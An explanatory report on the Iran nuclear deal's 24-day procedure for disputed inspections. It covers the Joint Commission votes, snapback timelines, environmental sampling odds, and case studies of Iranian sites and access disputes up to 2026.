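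The text as a whole suggests that Iran could not ignore the Joint Commission's decision. *Annex IV*, which sets out the Commission's rules (available from the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS), states that five votes "decide" access disputes. The vote and the three-day deadline would have little purpose if Iran could ignore the result. But the Commission did not have to advise Iran to let inspectors in. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Limits Inspectors' Access to Suspicious Sites* noted that the members could choose another remedy.

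Only the IAEA can start this procedure. A government that suspects a site must first persuade the agency to act, and Alterman thought commentators had given too little attention to the chance that it might refuse. The agency's head answers to the Board of Governors, whose membership changes. The six powers had some influence because they paid nearly half of the agency's budget.

### When the count begins

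The 24 days start when the IAEA requests access. Before that, the agency states its concern and Iran explains, and the deal sets no deadline for this exchange. Samore therefore called it the "24-day (plus)" procedure. Some early summaries obscured this. The Bipartisan Policy Center placed Iran's first explanations inside the 14 days, and *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) labelled the request for clarification "Day 0", which makes the access request appear to follow the next day.

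The deal does not explain the missing deadline. The drafters may have seen the first exchange as ordinary safeguards work that would usually end without a dispute. Under the Additional Protocol, the agency must also let a state clarify a question before requesting entry. But according to Samore, the agency can skip this step under the Protocol if delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Section Q has no such exception.

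Fradkin and Libby described how Iran could exploit the gap. It could ask what had prompted the concern, say that it needed to send experts to a remote site, and deliver its answer in instalments. They also complained that the deal does not specify who judges whether the explanations are good enough. But the text suggests an answer, because the test is whether Iran's explanations resolve "the IAEA's concerns", and the IAEA is the natural judge of that. Nothing obliges it to wait for the last instalment. Alterman added that a very long silence would break Iran's general promise to carry out the deal in good faith. The exchange could therefore last as long as the IAEA tolerated it, which might be quite long if its leaders wanted to avoid a confrontation.

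### One request on the calendar

The table follows an imaginary request in 2017, when all eight members were still in the deal. Iran refuses at every stage, and both sides use all the time they have. The four weeks before the access request are arbitrary, since that period has no limit.

| Date | Day | What happens | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | not counted | The IAEA states its concern and asks Iran to explain | 75 |
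| 1 March | 0 | The IAEA requests access in writing | 76 |
| 15 March | 14 | Time runs out for Iran and the IAEA to agree | 78 |
| 22 March | 21 | The Joint Commission must have given its advice | 78 |
| 25 March | 24 | Iran must have carried it out; a member files a formal complaint | 78, 36 |
| 9 April | 39 | The Commission's 15 days to resolve the complaint end | 36 |
| 24 April | 54 | Another 15 days end, for foreign ministers, an Advisory Board or both | 36 |
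| 29 April | 59 | The Commission's last five days end; the member notifies the Security Council | 36 |
| 29 May | 89 | The Council's 30 days end, and UN sanctions return at midnight | 37 |

The Commission has a week to decide, but its coordinator, the EU's foreign policy chief, can take up to three days to convene an urgent meeting. If a member asked for one on 15 March, the first session might not take place until 18 March, which would leave four days for a decision.

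### If Iran still refuses

After day 24, the dispute moves to the deal's general complaints procedure, in paragraphs 36 and 37. Any other member can use it to bring a complaint against Iran, and Iran can use it against any of them. The Joint Commission has 15 days to resolve the complaint. The foreign ministers can then take another 15 days, during which a three-member Advisory Board can give an opinion. Each side appoints one member, and the third is independent. The Commission has five days to consider the board's opinion, which is not binding.

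The Commission and the ministers can extend their periods by consensus. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back* (2020) says that the deal limits neither the number of extensions nor their length. According to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, three European governments began one such discussion in January 2020, and it was extended indefinitely within three weeks. Iran could not impose an extension on an unwilling complainant, because consensus requires the complainant's agreement.

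A complainant that remains dissatisfied can stop carrying out its own side of the deal, wholly or partly, and can notify the Security Council of what it considers "significant non-performance". The notification starts snapback, under which the Council's earlier sanctions on Iran apply again after 30 days unless it adopts a new resolution to keep them off. A permanent member can therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution. If no member proposes the resolution within ten days, the Council's president must do so.

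The United States, Britain or France could therefore start snapback and then veto the resolution that would have stopped it. Russia and China could not preserve the sanctions relief by voting to continue it. Washington needed every European vote in the Joint Commission to force a contested inspection, but snapback needed no vote there. A commentary in The Washington Times (2015) wrongly claimed that restoring UN sanctions would also require every European vote.

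It was also unclear whether a state had to go through the 35-day complaints procedure before going to the Council. Paragraph 37 calls for the notification to describe the complainant's good-faith efforts to exhaust that procedure, but resolution 2231 only "encourages" its use, and Samore concluded that the law did not require it. NIAC, an Iranian-American group, argued that the United States could appeal to the Council immediately and start the complaints procedure at the same time. In the imaginary case, a state that went to the Council on 25 March would bring the sanctions back at the end of 24 April, on day 54. It would probably be within its rights, but it might have trouble persuading other governments that it had given diplomacy a chance.

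The returning sanctions would not apply to contracts that companies had already signed with Iran, provided the work was consistent with the deal and the Council's resolutions. This protected firms that had relied on the deal but also weakened the penalty.

### Which steps each total counts

In 2015 people quoted at least six different figures for how long Iran could hold out. The Bipartisan Policy Center said 54 days. Fradkin and Libby said 63 or 78 days, plus three open-ended periods. Fox News' *Inspection policy lined out in Iran deal raising questions* reported an estimate of 65 days for restoring sanctions. William Tobey, a former American nuclear security official, gave a figure of 85 days, according to a summary of his argument in The Tower. The figures differ mostly because they start and stop counting at different points.

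| Total | Steps it counts | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 24 days | 14 + 7 + 3 | Iran must carry out the Commission's advice |
| 54 days (Bipartisan Policy Center) | 24 + 30 days of the complaints procedure | The dispute goes to the Security Council |
| 54 days (direct route) | 24 + the Council's 30 | Sanctions return |
| 59 days | 24 + all 35 days of the complaints procedure | The dispute goes to the Council |
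| 63 days (Fradkin and Libby) | Apparently 14 + 7 + 7 + 35 | The dispute goes to the Council |
| 65 days (Fox News) | Apparently 35 + 30, starting from the complaint | Sanctions return |
| 78 days (Fradkin and Libby) | Apparently 14 + 7 + 7 + 50 | The dispute goes to the Council |
| 85 days (Tobey) | The summary gives no breakdown | Sanctions return |
| 89 days | 24 + 35 + 30 | Sanctions return |

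The two 54-day figures match by coincidence. The Bipartisan Policy Center's count leaves out the Commission's last five days and ends when the dispute reaches the Council. On the direct route, the sanctions would already be back by day 54.

Fradkin and Libby did not publish their calculations, but they describe the Commission's seven days as two periods, one for consultation and one for advice, whereas paragraph 78 sets a single seven-day limit for both. For their higher figure, they also seem to have counted the ministers' and the Advisory Board's time consecutively, although under paragraph 36 the two work in parallel and the whole stage is a "30-day process". Correcting those errors and adding back Iran's three days brings both totals to 59.

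Of the three periods described as open-ended, the first exchange has no time limit. The second, in which Iran and the IAEA look for an agreement, falls within the Commission's seven days. The deal sets no deadline for the third, the choice of the Advisory Board, so Iran could delay it, but the ministers' 15 days would continue to run.

Under the procedure, inspectors should get in within 24 days plus the time taken by the first exchange. If a complainant acted at each deadline and agreed to no extensions, Iran could refuse access for 54 to 89 days plus the first exchange before UN sanctions returned. A complainant could shorten this period by going to the Security Council before day 24.

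### Five votes out of eight

The Joint Commission consisted of the United States, Britain, France, Germany, the EU, Russia, China and Iran, with one vote each. Most decisions required consensus, so Iran could veto them. Access disputes could instead be decided by majority vote, which allowed the five Western members to outvote Iran, Russia and China by five to three.

The five Western members had no votes to spare, because the rules required five votes in favour and an abstention had the same effect as a vote against. If Germany had doubts about an inspection, the other four would need the support of Russia or China. Any four members could block a request, so Iran, Russia and China needed to win over only one Western member. Some American critics feared that trade with Iran would make European governments reluctant to vote for a confrontation. But Iran could not prevent a decision by staying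 away, because the rules set no minimum attendance.

When the United States left the deal in 2018, the European members could no longer approve an inspection without Russia or China. Annex IV requires the "affirmative vote of five JCPOA participants", and neither it nor paragraph 78 lowers that threshold when a member leaves. Britain, France, Germany and the EU had four votes between them, so Iran, Russia and China could together block an inspection. A European lawyer might have argued that the drafters had wanted a simple majority, which would be four of the remaining seven members, but Iran had no reason to accept fewer than the five votes specified.

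After the American departure, Britain and France could still trigger snapback by notifying the Council and vetoing the resolution to continue sanctions relief. But they could no longer count on having a Commission decision that Iran had defied. Iran could say that it had followed the procedure to the end and that the Commission had asked nothing of it. It would then be harder for a European government to justify ending the deal, because it would have to rely on its own judgement of a suspect site.

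### The argument over the design in 2015

Supporters stressed that Iran could no longer stall indefinitely. The Carnegie Endowment (2015), an American think tank, observed that if Iran was still refusing on day 25, it would be in breach and sanctions could return. Samore noted that Iran's older agreements set no deadline for resolving a dispute over access to a suspect site and specified no penalty for refusal. By the summer of 2015, three years had passed since the IAEA first asked for access to the part of the Parchin military complex where it suspected nuclear weapons work.

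Critics asked, for example in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article (2015), why the deal extended the timeline for inspecting suspect sites from the Additional Protocol's 24 hours to 24 days or more. This comparison is misleading because the 24 hours is the notice inspectors must give before a visit, while the 24 days is the most time Iran had to end a dispute about one. Under the deal's terms, the procedure also leaves the Protocol intact, so the IAEA could still ask to enter on a day's notice.

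The critics had a better argument about how Iran would behave. In his US Senate testimony, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, David Albright (2015) took no position on the deal. He credited it with attaching consequences to a refusal, which the Protocol had not done, but said it did not secure prompt access. As far as he could establish, 24 days was a compromise between Iran's demand for three months and a demand for a few days at most. Tobey expected Iran to answer any request for 24-hour access by citing the 24-day procedure. Albright wanted the other powers to respond to any delay beyond 24 hours, for example by slowing their approval of Iran's nuclear imports, so that Iran would not treat three weeks as normal.

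The Obama administration had made this criticism easier. Hibbs and Persbo recall that in April the press quoted Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz as expecting "anywhere, anytime" access. In July, according to The Washington Times (2015), Secretary of State John Kerry told Fox News that he had never discussed such access in four years and that no country on earth had it. Moniz, appearing beside him, said 24 days was enough. Whether it is enough depends on what traces survive a clean-up.

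Kerry was right that a sovereign state was unlikely to agree to unlimited inspection in a negotiation. Officials told reporters that such inspection was possible only under military occupation. But there were precedents for something close to it. Iraq had been required to allow it, though it often failed to comply. Albright also cited South Africa, which voluntarily let inspectors go anywhere at any time "within reason", which in practice meant that they didn't ask to visit in the middle of the night.

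The critics also worried about having to disclose intelligence. UNSCOM could wait until it reached the gate of an Iraqi site to name it, but the IAEA would have to name a site in Iran and explain its suspicion weeks before it could enter. The JCPOA asks for the basis of the concern and "relevant information" but does not oblige the IAEA to identify its sources. The Bipartisan Policy Center overstated this requirement when it warned that intelligence agencies might stop helping inspectors if the IAEA had to give Iran everything it knew. Even so, a single specific detail can expose an informant, and if the IAEA disclosed very little, Iran could more easily call the request baseless. Samore accepted that governments might sometimes keep what they knew to themselves and watch or sabotage a site instead.

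The most serious objection was that punishing Iran for refusing one visit could end inspectors' additional access everywhere else. The penalty, snapback, would restore all the UN sanctions at once, and Iran had warned that it might then abandon the deal. The Bipartisan Policy Center predicted that inspectors would hesitate to pursue weak leads, because nobody would want "a diplomatic fracas over a shed".

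Tobey described how Iran could exploit this by refusing access until about day 70 and then inviting the inspectors in. In the imaginary case, that would be 10 May, when the Council's 30 days would already be running. Under Resolution 2231, the complaining state can call off snapback by reporting that the issue is resolved. That state would have to choose between accepting a very late visit and destroying the deal over a site that Iran had just opened. Most governments would probably accept the visit.

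Smaller penalties were available. Paragraph 36 let a dissatisfied complainant suspend its own commitments "in part", and Albright urged Congress to have the administration prepare a range of responses, with snapback as the most severe. The milder ones included restoring some national sanctions, delaying civil nuclear cooperation and blocking sensitive exports. But the deal did not specify which of these would follow a refused inspection, so governments would have had to agree on a response during a crisis. Iran's warning also covered renewed American or European sanctions, which made the milder responses risky too.

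The threat of snapback could still discourage Iran from refusing access, and Samore thought it might be the most effective way to deal with violations. Hibbs and Persbo noted that its effect could change over time. Iran might feel safer refusing as more sanctions ended, or it might become more careful as the end of the restrictions approached, because a late dispute could prevent them from ending as planned.

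The negotiators also set the penalty to expire before the procedure. Access disputes would go through the 24-day procedure for 15 years, but snapback would expire ten years after the deal took effect, which SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, dates to 18 October 2015. For about the last five years, Iran would still have had 24 days to end a dispute, but UN sanctions would no longer have returned automatically if it missed the deadline. American officials said the six powers had privately agreed to seek a five-year extension from the Council, which Iran refused to recognise. The extension was never needed, because UN sanctions returned through snapback in September 2025, a few weeks before the mechanism was due to expire.

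## What evidence survives a 24-day wait

The 24-day limit was useful only if inspectors could still find something on day 24. President Barack Obama argued that they could, saying in July 2015 that a nuclear facility is not something "you put on a dolly" and wheel away, and that nuclear material "leaves a trace", as quoted by the Bipartisan Policy Center. He was largely right about uranium, but some weapons work needs no uranium, and a thorough enough clean-up can prevent sampling from finding traces.

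### From a cotton swipe to a laboratory

Inspectors look for traces by environmental sampling. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, every process releases a little material, however well sealed the equipment. The particles settle as dust, which inspectors collect by wiping surfaces with cotton squares ten centimetres wide. They can also take samples of soil and plants.

According to the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*, the swipes go to a laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria. Staff there screen the swipes and label them with codes so that the 24 partner laboratories that help analyze them do not know where they came from. The methods can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium.

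The most informative test examines single particles. A mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight, measures how much of each isotope a particle contains. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that matters most for bombs. A particle with a higher share of uranium-235 has been through enrichment, and one with a lower share is usually left over from it. Uranium-236 forms in reactors, so its presence suggests that some of the material came from used reactor fuel. Even a particle with the natural mix of isotopes can be suspicious if its chemical form does not occur in nature. The IAEA calls such particles "anthropogenic", or man-made.

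Laboratories can also analyze everything on the swipe in bulk. This is more sensitive, but it gives only an average, so a few highly enriched grains could go undetected among ordinary uranium dust.

Almost no uranium decays in 24 days. Half of any quantity of uranium-238 decays in about 4.5 billion years. The half-life is about 704 million years for uranium-235 and about 245,000 years for uranium-234, a rare natural isotope. A speck of natural uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across contains roughly 13 billion uranium atoms, and on average fewer than one of them decays in 24 days. Iran could therefore benefit from a delay only by removing or covering the particles.

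### What a clean-up does to the odds

The IAEA compares the problem to cleaning a kitchen, where a speck always remains. But inspectors still have to find the speck. Let p be the chance that one sample picks up a detectable particle. If the samples are independent, the chance that n of them find at least one trace is:

P(at least one trace) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that every sample misses. Suppose p is 10% in an untouched workshop, 1% after careful cleaning, and 0.1% after workers have removed the building and scraped the ground. These values are invented to illustrate how quickly the odds can change.

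| Samples taken | Untouched (p = 10%) | Cleaned (p = 1%) | Demolished and scraped (p = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| Samples needed for a 95% chance | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |

The IAEA analyses a little over 400 environmental samples a year from around the world, so it could hardly make up for evidence lost when a building is demolished by taking more swipe samples.

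Real samples are not independent. Inspectors improve their odds by looking for drains, cracks and ventilation ducts that cleaners tend to miss. But if Iran has replaced a whole floor, swipes of that floor will probably all fail, so fifty are not much better than five.

By the same numbers, a negative result proves little after a clean-up. An analyst might think there is a 50% chance that a site held uranium. If the site is untouched and 50 samples contain no uranium, Bayes' rule lowers her estimate to about 0.5%. After careful cleaning, the same result lowers it only to 38%, and after demolition only to 49%.

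### Four sites in Iran

| Site | From first request to sampling | What Iran changed | What the samples contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric | About five and a half months, February to August 2003 | Renovated the workshop | Low and highly enriched uranium |
| Lavisan-Shian | Six days, June 2004 | Had already removed every building | No nuclear material |
| Parchin | More than three years, 2012 to September 2015 | Altered the site from 2012 | Two man-made uranium particles |
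| Turquzabad | Less than two months, January to February 2019 | Had already removed containers and scraped the ground | Natural, low-enriched and slightly depleted uranium |

Kalaye Electric was a workshop in Tehran where Iran admitted making centrifuge parts but denied ever using nuclear material. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) reports that Iran first refused a visit, then let inspectors see part of the workshop in March and all of it in May. Inspectors could not take samples until August, when they noticed considerable changes to the premises. Iran said it was turning a storage building into a laboratory. The IAEA warned in its August report that the changes might make the sampling less accurate.

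The samples still contained enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. The IAEA discussed the results with Iran on 16 September. In a letter of 21 October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas. According to the IAEA's November report, the tests had used 1.9 kilograms of gas that Iran had said was lost through leaking valves. The IAEA's Board had also given Iran until the end of October to cooperate, so the particles were only part of the reason for the admission.

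The highly enriched particles turned out to be less incriminating than they first looked. Iran said it had never enriched uranium above 1.2% with centrifuges, and that these particles had arrived on imported parts. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) found that most of the highly enriched contamination matched the imported parts reasonably well, but the agency could not yet explain why so many of the particles at Kalaye were enriched to 36%. By November 2004 the IAEA (2004) thought the evidence tended to support Iran's claim of foreign origin for much of the contamination. A swipe can thus expose a false denial within weeks, but working out who enriched the uranium may take more than a year and require help from other governments.

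Inspectors reached Lavisan-Shian, a former military research site in Tehran, on 28 June 2004, six days after asking for access and well inside what would later be the 24-day limit. But Iran had already removed all the buildings, at some point after November 2003. It said the city had reclaimed the land after a dispute with the Ministry of Defence, and it supplied documents to support this. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, write that the clean-up made environmental sampling impossible, but the IAEA did take soil and plant samples. These contained no nuclear material, though the IAEA cautioned that the demolition would have made any such material very hard to detect.

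The negative result was probably wrong. After years of analysing other information, the IAEA concluded in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) that people at Lavisan-Shian had drilled at least one disc of natural uranium metal into flakes in 2003 and processed the flakes chemically. Equipment removed from the site may also have carried traces of uranium. In January 2006 inspectors sampled equipment at a technical university, and the IAEA (2006) reported a few particles of natural and highly enriched uranium. Diplomats quoted in Dawn's *Traces of HEU found* linked the highly enriched particles to Lavisan-Shian.

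Parchin is harder to judge. The IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives for nuclear weapons in a building there. The Bipartisan Policy Center described the site as razed and paved over, although the building was still standing when the IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, visited in September 2015. Iranian staff had taken samples there a few days earlier. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site*, inspectors directed the sampling but were not physically present.

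FDD's *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016) drew attention to a footnote in the IAEA's final assessment that mentioned particles of man-made uranium. American officials thought the particles probably came from past weapons work. The IAEA considered two particles too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material there. The particles might have been the last remains of a larger amount or dust from somewhere else, and after three years of alterations to the site, sampling could not show which.

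Turquzabad, an open-air store for shipping containers in Tehran, is better evidence that uranium survives a clean-up. Satellite images showed Iran removing items in July and August 2018 and scraping the ground from early November. In January 2019 Iran told the IAEA that the site had held no undeclared nuclear material. Inspectors took samples in February and found many man-made particles of natural uranium. Later analysis also found low-enriched and slightly depleted particles, similar to those on imported centrifuge parts.

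Iran had about six months to clean up Turquzabad after emptying it, and it still left traces. But it had removed the most important evidence. The IAEA judged that some containers were moved intact to an unknown location, and Iran said it could not identify where they or their contents were.

Traces of uranium can last much longer than 24 days. At Varamin, which the IAEA believes was a pilot plant for processing uranium, Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004 and scraped and landscaped the ground. Inspectors found man-made uranium there in 2020. Newsday reported that samples taken in 2024 from a site in Syria also contained uranium. The site is allegedly linked to Deir el-Zour, where Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007.

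Iran suggested that somebody might have planted the particles at Turquzabad, Varamin and a third site, Marivan. In 2022 the IAEA said Iran had supplied no evidence for this. In 2025 Iran replied that its security services had found further clues of sabotage. Swipe samples alone cannot rule out planting, because a saboteur would need very little uranium. But planted particles would not explain the missing containers, or why satellite images contradicted Iran's claim that Varamin had made sodium sulphate, an industrial salt.

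### What could be gone by day 24

All four sites came under suspicion for work involving uranium, or for tests that might have involved it. Other work towards a bomb leaves much less evidence behind. The table lists types of evidence from longest-lasting to shortest-lasting.

| Activity | Evidence it leaves | What Iran could probably remove in 24 days |
|---|---|---|
| Processing or enriching uranium | Particles in dust, drains and soil; contaminated equipment | The uranium and most equipment, but not every particle unless it strips or demolishes the building |
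| Explosive tests without nuclear material | Bunkers, test chambers, blast damage, explosive residue, instruments | Instruments and most residue; large structures only by visible demolition |
| Making centrifuges without uranium | Machine tools, special metals, finished parts | Nearly everything distinctive |
| Computer modelling and paperwork | Files, computers, notes | Everything on the site, often within hours |

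Even at a uranium site, machinery can be removed quickly. In 2003 Iran dismantled a pilot plant for enriching uranium with lasers at Lashkar Ab'ad and moved the equipment to a storage site in Karaj. It said it did both in May, but it did not show inspectors the equipment until late October. Uranium particles would have lasted longer, but inspectors could not have learned from them how well the lasers worked.

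Explosive tests for nuclear weapons are difficult to identify because armies set off explosives for many ordinary reasons. Iran said the bunkers at Marivan had sheltered a bomb disposal unit. The IAEA suspected nuclear weapons work because it had information about shielding for neutron detectors, instruments that can show whether a weapon's trigger has worked. These instruments are much easier to remove than a bunker. A test that included some uranium would be easier to detect. Albright and colleagues believe that tests at Parchin used uranium in a small device meant to start the chain reaction.

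A centrifuge workshop contains uranium only if somebody brings it in. If Iran was right about the contamination at Kalaye, imported parts carried some of the uranium particles there. A workshop that made new parts from clean metal would have no such particles for a swipe sample to pick up, and its lathes could pass as ordinary industrial equipment once the finished rotors were gone.

Documents and computer models are the easiest to remove, as UNSCOM suspected after its wait outside Iraq's Ministry of Agriculture. Copies or witnesses may survive elsewhere, but 24 days gives a government time to deal with those too. (Digital records raise further problems, which matter most for AI developers.)

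### Who was right in 2015?

Specialists disagreed about these limits when the deal was new. Energy Secretary Moniz, a nuclear physicist, was confident that environmental sampling would detect work with nuclear material even after a 24-day wait. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's inspections department, and David Albright worried about small operations that Iran could move or clean up in that time. They worried less about a large enrichment plant, which would be hard to dismantle unnoticed.

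The Bipartisan Policy Center argued that Iran would most likely use a secret site for weapons research, which sampling was worst at detecting. Iran already knew how to enrich uranium, and the deal would let it do so on an industrial scale after 15 years. It had more to learn about building a weapon, and this research was easier to hide.

Later findings mostly support Moniz on uranium. Turquzabad still held traces after about six months, and Varamin after sixteen years, so a 24-day delay alone is unlikely to erase them. But Lavisan-Shian is a serious exception, and there may be others. Inspectors discover a failed clean-up when they find particles, but a successfully cleaned site may look innocent. The known cases therefore probably make sampling look more reliable than it is.

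The critics had a stronger case about work that didn't involve uranium. No result from Turquzabad or Varamin suggests that a swipe could detect a computer model or a clean centrifuge part. Parchin also gives some support to their concern about explosive testing, though Iran had years there rather than 24 days. The deal's deadline protected uranium traces well, and they are an important kind of evidence, but inspectors had to depend on other sources for the rest.

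Moniz's claim was also limited. Sampling can show that uranium was present, which may be enough to prove that Iran broke its agreement, but it does not recover the uranium. By 2022 the IAEA had known about the particles from Turquzabad for three years and still could not say where the missing material was.

### When satellites see the clean-up

Iran could scrub a building without being seen, but scrubbing tends to miss particles. Demolition removes more of them and is easy to see from above. Once the IAEA named a site, governments and private analysts could watch it with satellites for the rest of the 24 days.

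The timing of a clean-up can be informative. At Marivan, images showed demolition from July 2019, immediately after the IAEA told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad. Iran said a private buyer had knocked the buildings down to recover metal. That is possible, but the timing would have been a remarkable coincidence. Trucks at Marivan in the summer of 2018 also resembled those at Turquzabad while Iran was emptying it, which suggested a link between the sites.

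Inspectors can also use images to check what a government says about a site's past. Iran claimed that there was no activity at part of Marivan between 1994 and 2018, but the IAEA's images contradicted this. When Iran called the agency's photographs of the bunkers fabricated, inspectors could compare them with satellite images and with what they had seen on their visit.

A satellite image of a demolition seldom shows why it happened. In June 2025 Israel twice bombed the Mojdeh site in Tehran, which the IAEA had linked to Iran's former weapons programme, according to Al-Monitor (2025). Iran International reported that satellite images analysed by Albright's institute showed Iran clearing the site between early July and mid-August. The institute thought this would probably erase evidence of nuclear work, and it may well have, but people also clear bombed buildings for ordinary reasons. The IAEA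 had never been able to inspect Mojdeh, so it had no earlier samples for comparison.

Other intelligence can make up for some of the lost evidence. At Lavisan-Shian, photographs and documents helped the IAEA reach a conclusion that soil samples could not support. The agency had earlier looked for the missing uranium disc, in 2020 and 2021, at a declared laboratory in Tehran where Iran had once made similar discs. Inspectors could not identify it among the discs there, or rule out that Iran had melted it down and added it to the laboratory's declared stock.

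## How access disputes in Iran went in practice, 2015 to 2026

Nobody seems to have ever invoked the 24-day procedure. The main access dispute during the deal was over two undeclared locations in 2020. The IAEA relied on other legal rights and took about eight months to get into both. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and by late 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors back into the damaged ones.

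### Iranian samplers at Parchin

An earlier dispute, over Iran's past nuclear weapons research, ended just before the deal took effect. In July 2015 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a road map for settling it, with a separate confidential arrangement for the Parchin military complex. Under that arrangement, Iranian staff took swipe samples there in September while IAEA inspectors directed them from elsewhere. Amano, the agency's head, confirmed that Iranians had taken the samples but said the agency had monitored the process and could vouch for the samples.

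Details of the arrangement had leaked in August, and American opponents of the deal complained that Iran was investigating itself. The complaint was reasonable because a technician who hopes to find nothing can wipe lightly, pick a freshly painted patch or swap the cotton square for a clean one. Inspectors who choose the spots and watch without interruption can prevent a swap and most bad choices of surface. But from a distance they may miss a crack or a drain they would have noticed in the room.

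The two particles of man-made uranium in the samples are mildly reassuring, because clean substitutes would have contained none. Careless wiping is harder to rule out, but Iran's three years of alterations to the site probably removed more evidence than the samplers missed.

The compromise let Iran say that no foreigner had taken samples at a military site, and it gave the IAEA samples the agency considered authentic. In December 2015 the agency issued its final assessment, and its Board ended its consideration of the old questions. Iran later treated that decision as a promise that nobody would reopen those questions.

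### Why the 24 days never began

From January 2016, IAEA inspectors visited places in Iran at short notice under the Additional Protocol. In a note that the IAEA circulated (*Communication dated 8 June 2020 received from the Permanent Mission*, 2020), Iran's mission in Vienna counted 33 such visits in a single year, almost three-quarters of all those the agency made in comparable countries. No refusal from the deal's first years became public. The 24-day limit may have discouraged Iran from refusing, or the agency may have avoided asking to visit the most difficult places.

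FDD (2019), a hawkish American think tank, argued in August 2019 that the IAEA was too secretive about its inspections and had not shown that it was doing its duty. But the agency had taken samples at Turquzabad that February, and in July and August it was privately questioning Iran about three more places, so FDD's complaint about secrecy was stronger than its complaint about inaction.

When one of these inquiries led to a refusal, the IAEA did not take the dispute to the Joint Commission. The Carnegie Endowment had noted in 2015 that the IAEA was not a party to the deal and inspected Iran on its own legal authority. In January 2020, the IAEA told Iran that its requests were based on the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol and were unrelated to the JCPOA. The 24-day period never began because only a request under the deal could start it.

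Using the Additional Protocol instead of the deal's own access procedure made sense even apart from the law. The United States had left the deal, and the four remaining Western members no longer had the five votes needed to order an inspection. A breach of the safeguards agreement would also still count after the deal expired. The Europeans were already trying to keep another dispute from escalating. According to Iran Watch, they had begun the deal's general complaints procedure on 14 January in response to Iranian violations. They extended its deadlines on 23 January, three days before the IAEA first asked for access, and then indefinitely on 4 February, a week after Iran refused in writing. But the Additional Protocol set no deadline for ending a dispute.

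| Channel | When governments or the IAEA used it | Result for access |
|---|---|---|
| The 24-day procedure | Apparently never | None |
| Additional Protocol | January 2016 to February 2021 | Regular short-notice visits; about eight months to enter both disputed places |
| The deal's complaints procedure | January 2020 | None; the parties extended it indefinitely |
| Resolutions of the IAEA's Board | June 2020 and several later dates | Probably some help in 2020; little after the bombing |
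| Snapback | August and September 2025 | UN sanctions returned, but inspectors did not return to the bombed sites |
| Referral to the Security Council | September 2026 | No access to the bombed sites by late November |

Iran rejected the agency's distinction between the deal and safeguards. Its ambassador, Kazem Gharib Abadi, called the distinction "totally wrong" in his *Statement before The IAEA Board of Governors* (2020), because Iran was applying the Additional Protocol only as a result of the deal. The agency could still use the Protocol according to the Protocol's own terms for as long as Iran applied it. But Gharib Abadi was right that Iran's cooperation depended politically on the deal, as Iran showed when it stopped applying the Protocol eight months later.

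### Two undeclared places in 2020

The agency's questions were about work Iran might have done in 2002 and 2003. It saw no value in visiting Lavisan-Shian, which Iran had levelled years before. The other two sites were Varamin, a suspected uranium-processing plant, and Marivan, where Iran might have tested explosives. After about half a year without answers, the agency asked on 26 and 27 January 2020 to enter both sites and take samples.

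Iran refused access orally on 27 January and in writing the next day. It cited the Board's December 2015 decision and said it would not recognise "any allegation on past activities". Under the Additional Protocol, a state that cannot admit inspectors must make every reasonable effort to meet their needs another way, for example at an adjacent location. The IAEA complained that Iran had offered no such alternative.

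Rafael Grossi, who had succeeded Amano, met the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation in February, and officials held talks in Tehran in April and May. The agency then sent Iran more material, some of it public and some of it supplied by Iran in 2003. On 2 June, after keeping the inspectors out for four months, Iran wrote that it was willing to satisfy the requests, but that "legal ambiguities" remained and nobody should call its position a "denial".

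Iran objected mainly to the source of the allegations. It said the agency had shown it only copies of papers that were neither authentic nor public, and that intelligence services had fabricated the information. Iran was referring mainly to Israel, which had seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents in Tehran in 2018. Iran also argued that Israel should not be able to trigger an inspection under Iran's agreements, because Israel had never joined the NPT and a treaty cannot give rights to a state outside it.

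The legal argument is weak because the IAEA was using its own right of access, and receiving information from Israel did not transfer that right to Israel. The agency also said that it checked all such information against other evidence. If it could act only on public information, as Iran wanted, a government could shield a secret site from inspection by keeping it out of public sources.

Iran had a better argument that the requests might never end. It feared having to answer "thousands of pages of fabricated allegations", and the Additional Protocol sets no limit on the number of requests. An enemy with a large archive could keep supplying new leads, and each visit might reveal something useful to that enemy if the results leaked. Gharib Abadi complained that confidential information had already reached the media and research institutes. He told the Board that one place was a farm and the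 other a desert. He also said that no country would open its territory because of its enemy's continual allegations, even if a visit would prove them false.

He also argued that there was nothing urgent about activities from 17 years earlier. *Iran's Failure to Comply with IAEA Investigation Raises Concerns*, from the Arms Control Association, an American group, gave this argument some support. It said that Iran had probably violated its safeguards obligations but that these past activities posed no new threat. The lack of a new threat was a reason for patience with Iran, but Iran still had a duty to give access.

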